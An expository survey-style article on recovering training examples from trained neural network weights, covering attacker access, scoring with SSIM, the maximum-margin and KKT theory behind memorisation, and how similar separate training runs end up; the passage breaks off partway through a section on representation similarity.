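# Reconstructing Training Data from Neural Network Weights

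## What does it mean to reconstruct training data from weights?

Reconstructing training data means recovering actual training examples from a trained neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. The developer can then publish the weights and keep the examples private, but the weights sometimes leak a good deal of information about the examples. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that model owners tend to assume nothing leaks. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered recognisable copies of training photographs from the weights of a small image classifier, knowing nothing about the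 photographs except the range of their pixel values.

Reconstruction matters in practice because trained weights are now widely available. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, treat public weights as a new kind of data. Some were trained on sensitive material. Haim and colleagues give the example of a medical device containing a model trained on patient records, and *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) includes reconstruction experiments on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Reconstruction also interests interpretability researchers, who study what networks learn internally. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a direct way to check whether a network has memorised its data. The check works as long as the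 recovered detail comes from the weights and not from the researcher's assumptions about what images look like.

### A small classifier

The network that Haim and colleagues attacked is simple enough to serve as an example throughout. They took 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs, and labelled each one "animal" or "vehicle". Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. Each of the 1,000 units in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. A second layer of 1,000 units does the same with the outputs of the first, and a final unit combines the second layer's outputs into one number, whose sign indicates the class. The network has about 4.07 million weights.

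Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights, $\Phi(\theta; x)$ for the network's output on image $x$, and $y$ for the correct label, either $+1$ or $-1$. Haim and colleagues used the logistic loss, which for one image is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y\,\Phi(\theta;x)}\right).$$

This is about 0.69 when the output is zero. It shrinks towards zero as the output moves further onto the correct side, and grows when the output is on the wrong side. Adding it up over all 500 images gives the total loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ lists how fast the total loss rises as each weight rises, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Gradient descent repeats that step:

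$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. After a million steps with $\eta = 0.01$, the network classified all 500 training images correctly, along with 77.6% of images it had never met.

The training images influence the weights only through those gradients, and each gradient is a sum with one term per image. Tian and colleagues write training as $\theta_f = \mathcal{A}_H(D; \theta_0)$, where a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ with settings $H$ turns a dataset $D$ and starting weights $\theta_0$ into final weights $\theta_f$. Reconstruction tries to reverse this process and recover $D$. Since the starting weights are usually random, a second run on the same 500 images normally produces different final weights. An attacker therefore exploits a relation between one run's weights and that run's data, which doesn't require different runs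 to produce the same weights.

A network with 4 million weights has more than enough numbers to hold 500 photographs, which contain 500 × 3,072, or about 1.54 million, pixel values. Here, "overparameterised" means that a network has more weights than there are values in its training data, though elsewhere it often means simply that the network has more weights than the task needs. This capacity is not evidence that training stores a copy of the photographs. Very many settings of the weights classify all 500 images correctly, and the case for reconstruction depends on gradient descent favouring settings that satisfy particular equations in the data.

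### What the attacker holds

In the most demanding case, the attacker has the final weights and nothing else from the training run. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows the architecture (the layout of layers and units) and every weight, but neither the training examples nor how many there were. Haim and colleagues worked under nearly the same conditions, adding only the limits on pixel values. Such outside knowledge about the data is called a prior, and it is separate from access to the model. An attacker with every weight may know nothing about the data, or may have similar images, such as faces in general or even other photographs of a person in the training set. Wen and colleagues classify attacks by both access and prior knowledge. A striking result obtained with a rich prior is weaker evidence of what the weights contain than a modest result obtained without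 one.

Reconstruction is easier when the attacker also has the starting weights, because subtracting them from the final weights isolates what training changed. Outsiders would normally never see the random starting weights of a network trained from scratch, like the animal-and-vehicle classifier. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, identify two settings where outsiders would see the starting weights. One is fine-tuning, the further training of a public model on a smaller dataset. The other is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by exchanging updates to it while each keeps its own data. For language models, fine-tuning is the more common of the two. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, note that the base and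 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 are public, but the fine-tuning data are not.

Even when the owner keeps the weights private, an attacker may be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) shows that this access can be enough to reconstruct the training data of kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. For neural networks, Haim and colleagues suggest first using queries to copy the weights and then attacking the copy.

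The attacker may instead have only data that the owner released in place of the originals. Dataset distillation makes a small artificial dataset that trains a model about as well as a large real one. Synthetic data are examples produced by a model fitted to real data. Either may come with differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor, plus a small additive term in some versions. Without this guarantee, the privacy of the released data is an assumption that needs testing.

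### How much comes back

The strongest form of reconstruction is recovering the exact training examples. Its definition has to rule out trivial successes, because an attacker who outputs every possible image will include the training set without having learned anything about it. Wen and colleagues therefore require the reconstructed dataset to be the same size as the original. The attacker may generate extra candidates and select the best, but only without using information about the true data. In practice, "exact" is applied loosely. The images that Haim and colleagues recovered are noisy, and none of the ten attacks that Wen and colleagues benchmarked reproduced a training set perfectly.

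A weaker result is substitute data, meaning examples that train a model to similar performance without being the originals. Morris and colleagues aim for this when they search public web text for documents that would push a base model towards its fine-tuned version. Substitute data is easy to mistake for recovered training data, since a natural test of a reconstructed dataset is to train a new model on it and measure the accuracy. But Wen and colleagues trained an accurate model on a dataset generated by a model-copying method, and found that the generated images looked nothing like the real training set.

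An attacker may instead learn general properties of the dataset. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses base and fine-tuned weights to estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each source, for instance the proportion of each topic in a set of 5,000 news articles. It does not identify individual articles. An attack that produces examples can also reveal only general properties. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on a classifier of cats and dogs that yields pictures of cats and dogs. None of the pictures are from the training set, but the attacker still learns from them what sort of data to expect.

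Membership is the least informative grade, because the attacker learns only whether a particular example, which they must already have, was in the training set. Even that can do harm. Haim and colleagues point out that if a model was trained on records of people with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was among them probably reveals a diagnosis.

In principle, an attacker with a good enough membership test can reconstruct training data by testing every candidate and keeping those that pass. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves a version of this for an attacker who designs the family of data distributions and knows which member of it produced the data. Suppose the training set has $n$ examples, and the test recognises at least a fraction $q(n)$ of them while wrongly accepting non-members at a rate of order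 $\delta^2/n^2$. Then an algorithm exists that, with probability $1 - O(\delta)$, outputs only training examples, and the expected number it recovers is of order $n \cdot q(n)$. With $n = 500$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, the test can wrongly accept only one non-member in 25 million. The candidates also have to be few enough to search, or have a structure that shortens the search, as they do in part of the paper. Ordinary images meet neither condition, and with 256 levels per colour value there are roughly $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-sized pictures.

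### Neighbouring attacks

Model inversion is the attack people most often confuse with reconstruction. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts an input until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. Against a face-recognition model in which each class is one person, this can produce a recognisable face. When a class contains varied images, it produces something like their average. Haim and colleagues tried it on their own CIFAR classifier, generating 40,000 images from different starting points and settings, and most converged on similar blurry shapes. Wen and colleagues, however, count model inversion as the first reconstruction attack, while *Securing AI Systems* (2025) uses "data reconstruction" only for recovering specific training examples from a model's internals. The narrower definition is the useful one for asking what weights store about individual examples.

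Membership inference tests whether a given example was in the training data, typically by comparing the model's loss or output on that example with a reference model's. Reconstruction instead starts from the model and has to search for training examples.

Gradient inversion does recover individual examples, but from a gradient computed during training. In federated learning, a device may send such a gradient to a central server. Whoever receives it can adjust dummy images until they produce the same gradient, and the resulting images tend to resemble the real ones. The attack doesn't depend on memorisation. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* shows that full recovery is possible even when the network is untrained and its weights are random. Tian and colleagues describe gradient inversion as the special case of reconstruction from weights where training lasted a single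 step. The animal-and-vehicle classifier was trained for a million steps, and its final weights contain only the accumulated effect of those steps. Someone who sees only those weights has no single-step gradient to invert, so *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) rules the attack out for centrally trained models.

The direct approach is to prompt a generative model until it repeats its training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates this from inversion because the attacker solves no optimisation problem and only queries the model repeatedly with well-chosen prompts. The approach requires a model whose outputs are the same kind of thing as its training examples, so it cannot extract photographs from a classifier that returns one number.

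### Scoring a reconstruction

The simplest score is pixel distance. The squared distance between an original $x$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is $\sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$, summed over all pixel values, and lower is better. Loo and colleagues match the original and reconstruction with the smallest distance, remove both from the pool, and repeat until every original has a partner. This stops one good reconstruction from counting several times. Wen and colleagues guard against the same problem by measuring coverage, the fraction of distinct training examples that are the nearest match to at least one reconstruction.

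Pixel distance agrees poorly with human judgement, so most of this literature also reports the structural similarity index, or SSIM. Engineers use it mainly to check how much damage compression does to pictures and video. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, give the usual formula for a small window of two images $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

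Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two images, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the division stable. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. The overall score is the average over all windows, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only for identical images.

Two changes to an image can have the same pixel distance but very different SSIM scores. Take a fairly flat patch with average brightness 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an SSIM of about 0.98, and the patch looks almost unchanged. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random gives an SSIM of about 0.37, and the patch looks like static.

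The threshold for a successful reconstruction is a judgement call. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, call a reconstruction good if its SSIM with the nearest training image is at least 0.4, because candidates above about that level looked similar to their match. They say that no such formula agrees perfectly with human perception. The threshold is useful mainly for comparing counts of good reconstructions between experiments that use it.

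Both scores require the original image, so an attacker without the training set can't compute them. Haim and colleagues ran their search 100 times with 1,000 candidates per run, producing 100,000 candidates, some close to training images and some plain noise. They then found the best match for each training image and displayed the top 45. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier work, including some of their own, for relying on the originals in this way. They propose clustering similar candidates to pick out good ones without the originals. A high SSIM for a candidate chosen using the originals is good evidence that the weights contain the image, but few published scores measure whether an outsider could have found that candidate, which is a harder test.

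## Why do trained weights carry a record of individual examples?

For the logistic loss, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by the step size $\eta$ times

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)}}\; y_i\,\nabla\Phi(\theta;x_i).$$

Here $\nabla\Phi(\theta;x_i)$ is the gradient of the network's output on example $i$, not of the loss. The fraction in front of it is close to 1 for a badly misclassified example, one half when the output is zero, and close to 0 for an example classified correctly by a wide margin.

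A linear classifier outputs $w \cdot x$, so the gradient of its output on example $x_i$ with respect to $w$ is $x_i$. If the weights start at zero, they are a weighted sum of the training examples after any number of steps. In a deeper network, the gradients change as the weights move, so training adds up gradients taken at many different settings of the weights. Under certain assumptions, long enough training still brings the weights to nearly the same direction as a weighted sum of the examples' gradients, all taken at the final weights. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) and *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) together prove this.

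### The assumptions

The network must be homogeneous. This means that multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$:

$$\Phi(c\,\theta; x) = c^{k}\,\Phi(\theta; x).$$

The animal-and-vehicle classifier has three layers and $k = 3$, so doubling all its weights multiplies its output by eight. Biases, which are constants added to a unit's total, usually break this homogeneity. In the second layer, doubling all the weights would multiply the rest of the total by four but the bias only by two. First-layer biases preserve homogeneity, and Haim and colleagues kept only those. Skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, also break it.

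The loss must shrink exponentially as an output moves further onto the correct side. This is true of the logistic loss and the exponential loss $e^{-y\Phi}$, but not of the squared loss.

Training must follow gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Finally, the network must already fit the data. For the logistic loss, this means that at some moment the total loss falls below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. One example with an output of zero costs exactly that much, so a smaller total leaves no room for a misclassified example. (Haim and colleagues give the threshold as 1, which is right for the exponential loss. Their classifier finished below $10^{-6}$, so the difference has no effect on it.)

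A technical condition also excludes functions whose output varies too wildly with the weights. Without it, the direction of the weights can circle forever. The usual layers meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, the loss tends to zero and the length of the weight vector, $\|\theta\|$, grows without limit. Because the network is homogeneous, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss once every example is classified correctly, so no finite weights minimize it. The direction of the weights, $\theta/\|\theta\|$, does converge. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights approach in the limit solves a particular set of equations, and Ji and Telgarsky proved that the weights approach only one such direction.

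### The maximum-margin problem

The equations belong to an optimisation problem that nobody running gradient descent ever poses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The task is to find the shortest weight vector for which the network's output on every training example has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. For a homogeneous network, this is equivalent to fixing the length of the weight vector and maximizing the smallest margin.

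The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the first-order conditions for a problem with inequality constraints. A setting $\theta$ is a KKT point of this problem if there are numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, called multipliers, such that

$$\begin{aligned}
&\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla\Phi(\theta;x_i) && \text{(stationarity)}\\
&y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i && \text{(primal feasibility)}\\
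&\lambda_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i && \text{(dual feasibility)}\\
&\lambda_i = 0 \ \text{ whenever } y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i) \ne 1 && \text{(complementary slackness)}
\end{aligned}$$

Stationarity means that the weights are a weighted sum of the gradients at the training examples, with each gradient multiplied by the sign of its example's label. Primal feasibility restates the constraints. Dual feasibility means that no example has a negative coefficient in the sum, and complementary slackness means that only examples exactly on the margin can have nonzero coefficients. A ReLU unit, the kind in the animal-and-vehicle classifier, has a kink where its total is zero, and the conditions allow any slope there between the slopes on the two sides.

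The trained weights are the KKT point scaled up by an unknown factor. Stationarity and dual feasibility still hold after scaling, with adjusted multipliers, but the 1 in primal feasibility and complementary slackness becomes an unknown margin.

A rough argument shows why training ends up here. Suppose the smallest margin is 10 and another example has a margin of 12. The second example's gradient then counts about $e^{-2}$, or 14%, as much as the first's in each step. Now double all the weights of a three-layer network. The margins become 80 and 96, and the ratio falls to $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins move the weights. Because the weights keep growing while their direction settles, the growth must point in the same direction as the weights, so the weights line up with a sum of gradients from these examples.

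In the animal-and-vehicle classifier, the gradient for a first-layer unit's incoming weights is the training image itself, multiplied by a number that depends on the image and the unit and is zero if the unit is off. At a KKT point, the incoming weights of each of the 1,000 first-layer units are therefore a weighted sum of the margin images, with each unit having its own coefficients. A later section takes up the harder question of whether an attacker can separate these sums into individual images.

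### A worked example

Take a linear classifier with two weights and no bias, and three training points. The shortest $w$ that meets the constraints is $(0.5, 0.5)$.

| Point | Label | Output $w \cdot x$ | Margin | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$ | $+1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| $(0, 2)$ | $+1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| $(-3, -3)$ | $-1$ | $-3$ | 3 | 0 |

Stationarity is easy to check:

$$0.25\,(2,0) + 0.25\,(0,2) + 0 \cdot (-1)\,(-3,-3) = (0.5,\, 0.5).$$

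The third point has a margin of 3, so its multiplier is zero. Deleting it, or moving it to $(-10, -1)$, leaves the solution unchanged. In the limit, the weights carry no record of an example off the margin, however much it contributed to training. If training starts from $w = 0$, this point supplies 60% of the first step. By the time $w$ reaches $(5, 5)$, it supplies about three billionths as much as the other two together.

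If the whole dataset were instead the single point $(1, 1)$, labelled $+1$, the shortest $w$ with $w \cdot (1,1) \ge 1$ would again be $(0.5, 0.5)$, this time with a multiplier of 0.5. Both datasets give the same $w$, so nobody could tell from $w$ which one produced it.

Adding a second linear layer does not help recover individual examples. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, show that for a two-layer linear network the KKT conditions determine only the sum $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$. In the worked example, that sum is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both datasets. A linear network in effect stores one weighted sum of its examples, while a ReLU network can store a different one in each unit. Reconstruction is therefore possible only if the equations relating the weights to the data rule out other datasets.

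### Squared loss and weight decay

For linear models trained with the squared loss, $\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, the corresponding result is older and simpler. If many settings fit the data exactly, gradient descent converges to the one closest to its starting point. Starting from zero, that is the minimum-norm solution:

$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \cdot x_i = y_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

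Its first-order condition is $w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, where the coefficients $\alpha_i$ can be positive or negative. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, each with target 1, again give $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, and so does the single point $(1,1)$ with target 1.

The squared loss differs from the logistic case in two ways. First, the constraints are now equalities, so an example can't drop out of the weighted sum by being correct by a wide margin. At $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ the point $(-3,-3)$ has an output of $-3$ and a target of $-1$, which counts as an error under the squared loss. Second, the weights stay finite, so the starting weights $w_0$ always affect the final weights, and the change $w - w_0$ is a weighted sum of the examples, rather than $w$ itself.

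Buzaglo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no precise description of the implicit bias existed for nonlinear networks trained with the squared loss. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) treats a special case, ReLU regression on high-dimensional data. It uses a minimum-norm problem in which each example adds an equality constraint for its target and an inequality constraint that fixes whether a unit is on or off.

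Weight decay gives a similar equation with far fewer assumptions. It adds a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, where $\mu$ sets the strength. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$. If training reaches a stationary point, the gradient of the total is zero there, and rearranging gives

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \Phi}\,\nabla\Phi(\theta;x_i).$$

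As Buzaglo and colleagues point out, this has the same form as the stationarity condition and holds for general loss functions. The network need not be homogeneous, and its weights need not grow forever, but training must converge. Every example contributes unless its loss is flat at the current output, so there is no sharp cut-off at the margin.

### Some KKT point, not the best one

The maximum-margin problem is convex for a linear classifier, so any KKT point is the global optimum. Most networks make the problem non-convex, and the theorem then guarantees only that the weights approach the direction of some KKT point, which may not be the global optimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

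The network has two ReLU units with incoming weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$. The training points are $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both labelled $+1$. Suppose that at the start the first unit is active on both points, with $v_1$ positive, and the second unit is active on neither. The second unit's gradient is then zero, so its weights never change. Gradient flow converges in direction to $w_1 = (0, 2)$, $v_1 = 2$, with zeros for the second unit. This is a KKT point with squared length 8. It isn't even a local optimum, because giving the second unit small nonzero weights allows the total length to shrink while still meeting the constraints. Vardi and colleagues show that this kind of start occurs with a fixed positive probability under standard random initialisation. If the two points lie in nearly opposite directions, the solution can be arbitrarily many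 times longer than the shortest one.

If training instead starts with each unit active on a different point and both outgoing weights positive, each unit grows towards its own point, and training approaches a different KKT point, with squared length about 3.9. The two networks also compute different functions. When both are scaled to a margin of 1, the first outputs 0 at $(1, 0)$ and the second outputs about 0.94.

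Both solutions satisfy all four conditions with the same two training examples. So the theorem alone gives no reason to expect two runs on the same data to have similar weights, or even to compute similar functions. The next section covers the empirical question of how similar real runs are.

Some architectures have stronger guarantees. Vardi and colleagues prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum. Two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights reach at least a local optimum if, at the limit, no hidden unit has an input of exactly zero on any training example. For reconstruction, though, it matters little whether the network reaches a global optimum, a local one or neither, because stationarity holds at every KKT point.

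### How far real training is from the theorem

The theorem describes a limit that no training run reaches, and training can approach it extremely slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies two ReLU units trained on two points, $-1$ and $1$. The best decision boundary is halfway between them. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost every initialization the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, halving the distance left after a million steps takes about a trillion steps. This result concerns the boundary's position and does not directly measure the error in the stationarity equation, but it is a good reason not to assume that a long run is close to the limit.

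Lyu and Li saw slow progress in practice too. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tracked the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin divided by $\|\theta\|^k$. With a constant step size, it was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and still rising. With a step size that grew as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. They also proved the weaker, finite-time version of the theorem that an attack on a real network has to rely on, in which training passes through points that approximately satisfy the KKT conditions.

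Real training also takes steps of finite size. Lyu and Li covered gradient descent only for networks whose output is a smooth function of the weights. This excludes ReLU networks, so the original theorem does not strictly apply to the animal-and-vehicle classifier. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, largely closed this gap by showing that the direction of a homogeneous ReLU network's weights approaches the set of KKT points, even with a constant step size and random batches of data. They assume that the normalised margin stays above some positive value late in training, and they don't show that the direction settles on a single point. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves convergence to one specific KKT direction, with explicit conditions on the initial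 weights and the step size, but only for one very small classifier.

Homogeneity has turned out to be partly dispensable. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, need only near-homogeneity, meaning that the departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than the output as the weights grow. This admits biases, skip connections and many common activation functions. In exchange, the network must fit the data more tightly before the argument applies. Under gradient flow, the weights of such networks still converge in direction. The KKT conditions hold as well if the output is continuously differentiable in the weights and its gradients behave regularly at large scale, but a ReLU network fails that test. The conditions are also those of a simplified network,

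$$\Phi_{\mathrm{H}}(\theta;x) = \lim_{r\to\infty} \frac{\Phi(r\theta;x)}{r^{k}},$$

which keeps only the part of the output that dominates when the weights are large. A bias on the final output, for instance, disappears from it. Normalisation layers and softmax attention remain outside the result, which rules out standard transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

The choice of optimiser changes the equation. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analyse Adam and Muon, which are both common in large-scale training. They assume a smooth homogeneous network, a decaying step size and weights that converge in direction. Gradient descent with momentum still leads to KKT points of the problem above. Adam leads to KKT points of a different problem, which measures the size of the weights by the largest single weight.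 For Muon, the problem uses a norm of whole weight matrices.

For Adam, the weighted sum of gradients no longer equals the weights. Its entry is zero for every weight smaller in magnitude than the largest, and for weights tied for the largest, the entry is either zero or has the same sign as the weight. These conditions still constrain the training data, but an attacker who assumes the network was trained with gradient descent would solve the wrong equations.

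## Do separate training runs on the same data reach similar solutions?

The two-unit network that Vardi and colleagues analysed can reach different KKT points from different starting weights, even with the same two training examples. They designed it to show what is possible, so it is weak evidence about ordinary runs. James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 blog post, *The "It" in AI Models Is the Dataset*, that with enough weights and training time, models trained on the same dataset converge to practically the same point, whatever their architecture or optimiser. He based this on his experience with large generative models.

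"The same point" can mean that two networks have similar outputs, similar internal representations or similar weights. Their representations are similar if their hidden layers organise the inputs in the same way, for instance by placing the same images close together. Within one architecture, identical weights guarantee identical representations and outputs, but networks with identical outputs can still differ in their representations and weights. Betker was writing about behaviour, so his claim is mainly about outputs.

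*FlowGenesis* (2026) compares the predictions, representations and weights of the same networks, trained with different random seeds on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The networks agreed on 90.3% to 91.5% of their predictions. Their representations scored between 0.87 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their weights scored only 0.41 to 0.45, even after an algorithm had paired up corresponding units. The three scores aren't strictly comparable, and these networks are unusual because they grow during training. But work on more ordinary networks also suggests that weights are the least similar of the three.

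### Same function, different weights

Two tiny networks show why weights can differ when outputs don't. Each takes a number $x$, has two ReLU units, and adds up what the units produce, so its output weights are $(1, 1)$. The first has input weights $(1,-1)$ and the second has $(-1,1)$. Both compute the absolute value of $x$:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = |x| = \text{ReLU}(-x) + \text{ReLU}(x).$$

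Averaging the two networks gives input weights $(0,0)$, so the averaged network outputs zero for every $x$. A network a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from the first to the second outputs $|1-2\alpha|\,|x|$. The error therefore grows until the halfway point and then falls back to its original level.

The second network is the first with its units swapped. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, called a permutation, does not change the network's function as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. The animal-and-vehicle classifier has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, so each setting of its weights has about $10^{5135}$ reorderings that compute the same function. Training from random starting weights is equally likely to reach any of them. If one reordering satisfies the KKT conditions, so do all the others, with the same training images and multipliers.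 Two runs could therefore satisfy equivalent equations and still look unrelated when compared weight by weight.

ReLU networks have a second symmetry. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the function unchanged. Unlike a permutation, this rescaling usually changes the length of the weight vector, so the maximum-margin problem and weight decay both favour some scalings over others.

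If the networks only have to agree on a particular dataset, the weights have even more freedom. For example, if one pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights attached to it can take any values without affecting the training outputs. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, measured this kind of freedom in a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 units. They looked for changes to one layer's weights that would leave the outputs on 10,000 training images unchanged, assuming the same units stayed on for each image. Such changes accounted for 16% to 64% of the dimensions in the second and third layers. The freedom has limits, because a large enough change switches some units on or off. But in a smaller network, with 64 units per layer, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far in these directions as in random ones before the outputs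 changed noticeably.

Stationarity requires the weights to be a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples, which is stricter than requiring the right outputs. A direction that has no effect on any training output is perpendicular to all of those gradients, so the weights can have no component along it. The black pixel's weights must therefore be zero. But gradient descent without weight decay never changes those weights, because their gradient is always zero. They keep their random starting values and become negligible only relative to the other weights, which keep growing.

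### Similar outputs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on language models. Pythia is a family of openly released language models, all trained on the Pile, a collection of English text with about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Van der Wal and colleagues added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each new random seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were grouped into batches, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

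Benchmark accuracy was close across the ten runs of each size, with two exceptions. Both were 410-million-weight runs in which the training loss suddenly spiked, and both finished with unusually low accuracy. The individual answers agreed much less well. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. On two science question sets, kappa settled at about 0.5. If a question has four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Kappa had been higher, about 0.7, after the first thousand training steps, but the likely reason is that the models were all making the same wrong choices. These are small models that get many questions wrong, and more capable ones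 might agree more often. At this scale, the dataset largely fixed how many questions a model got right but not which answer it gave to each one.

Runs can also resemble one another in how their outputs develop. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2024), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues tracked many image classifiers during training. They represented the class probabilities a network assigns to all the images as one point in a high-dimensional space. During training, the points for networks with different architectures, optimisers and starting weights all moved along nearly the same low-dimensional surface, or manifold. This surface is in the space of predictions, so the networks' weights could still have nothing in common.

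Agreement between networks on the training examples is a poor guide to their agreement on new ones. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with the same random shuffle of the labels. Both groups fitted the training images almost perfectly, so within each group the outputs on those images were nearly identical. On new images, only the networks trained with correct labels agreed with one another. A network that memorises shuffled labels learns no general rule that would determine its answer on a new image.

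### Similar internal representations

In an early study, *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different starting weights on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. All four had accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. To look for matching units, the researchers recorded how strongly each unit responded to the validation images, then paired every unit in one network with the most closely correlated unit in another. First-layer correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so the networks had learned some features in common, while others appeared in only one network. Groups of units often covered similar low-dimensional subspaces even when the individual units had no counterpart.

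Matches between single units seem rarer in language models. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a comparison of five separately trained GPT-2 models in which only 1% to 5% of neurons passed the test for universality.

Later methods compare whole layers. Canonical correlation analysis finds the linear combinations of units in one layer that correlate best with linear combinations of units in another, so reordering the units doesn't affect the result. Morcos and colleagues applied it to 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and learning rates (step sizes). The networks all reached a similar training loss but fell into five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rate. This is direct evidence against the strongest reading of Betker's claim, because a training setting influenced the solution even though the data were identical. Morcos and colleagues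 also found that wider networks learned representations more similar to each other than narrow networks did.

The most common measure today is centered kernel alignment (CKA), the scale used for the Fashion-MNIST representations above. For a set of inputs, it starts from a table $K$ whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product between a layer's responses to inputs $i$ and $j$. After centring each table, written $\bar{K}$, it compares the tables of networks $A$ and $B$:

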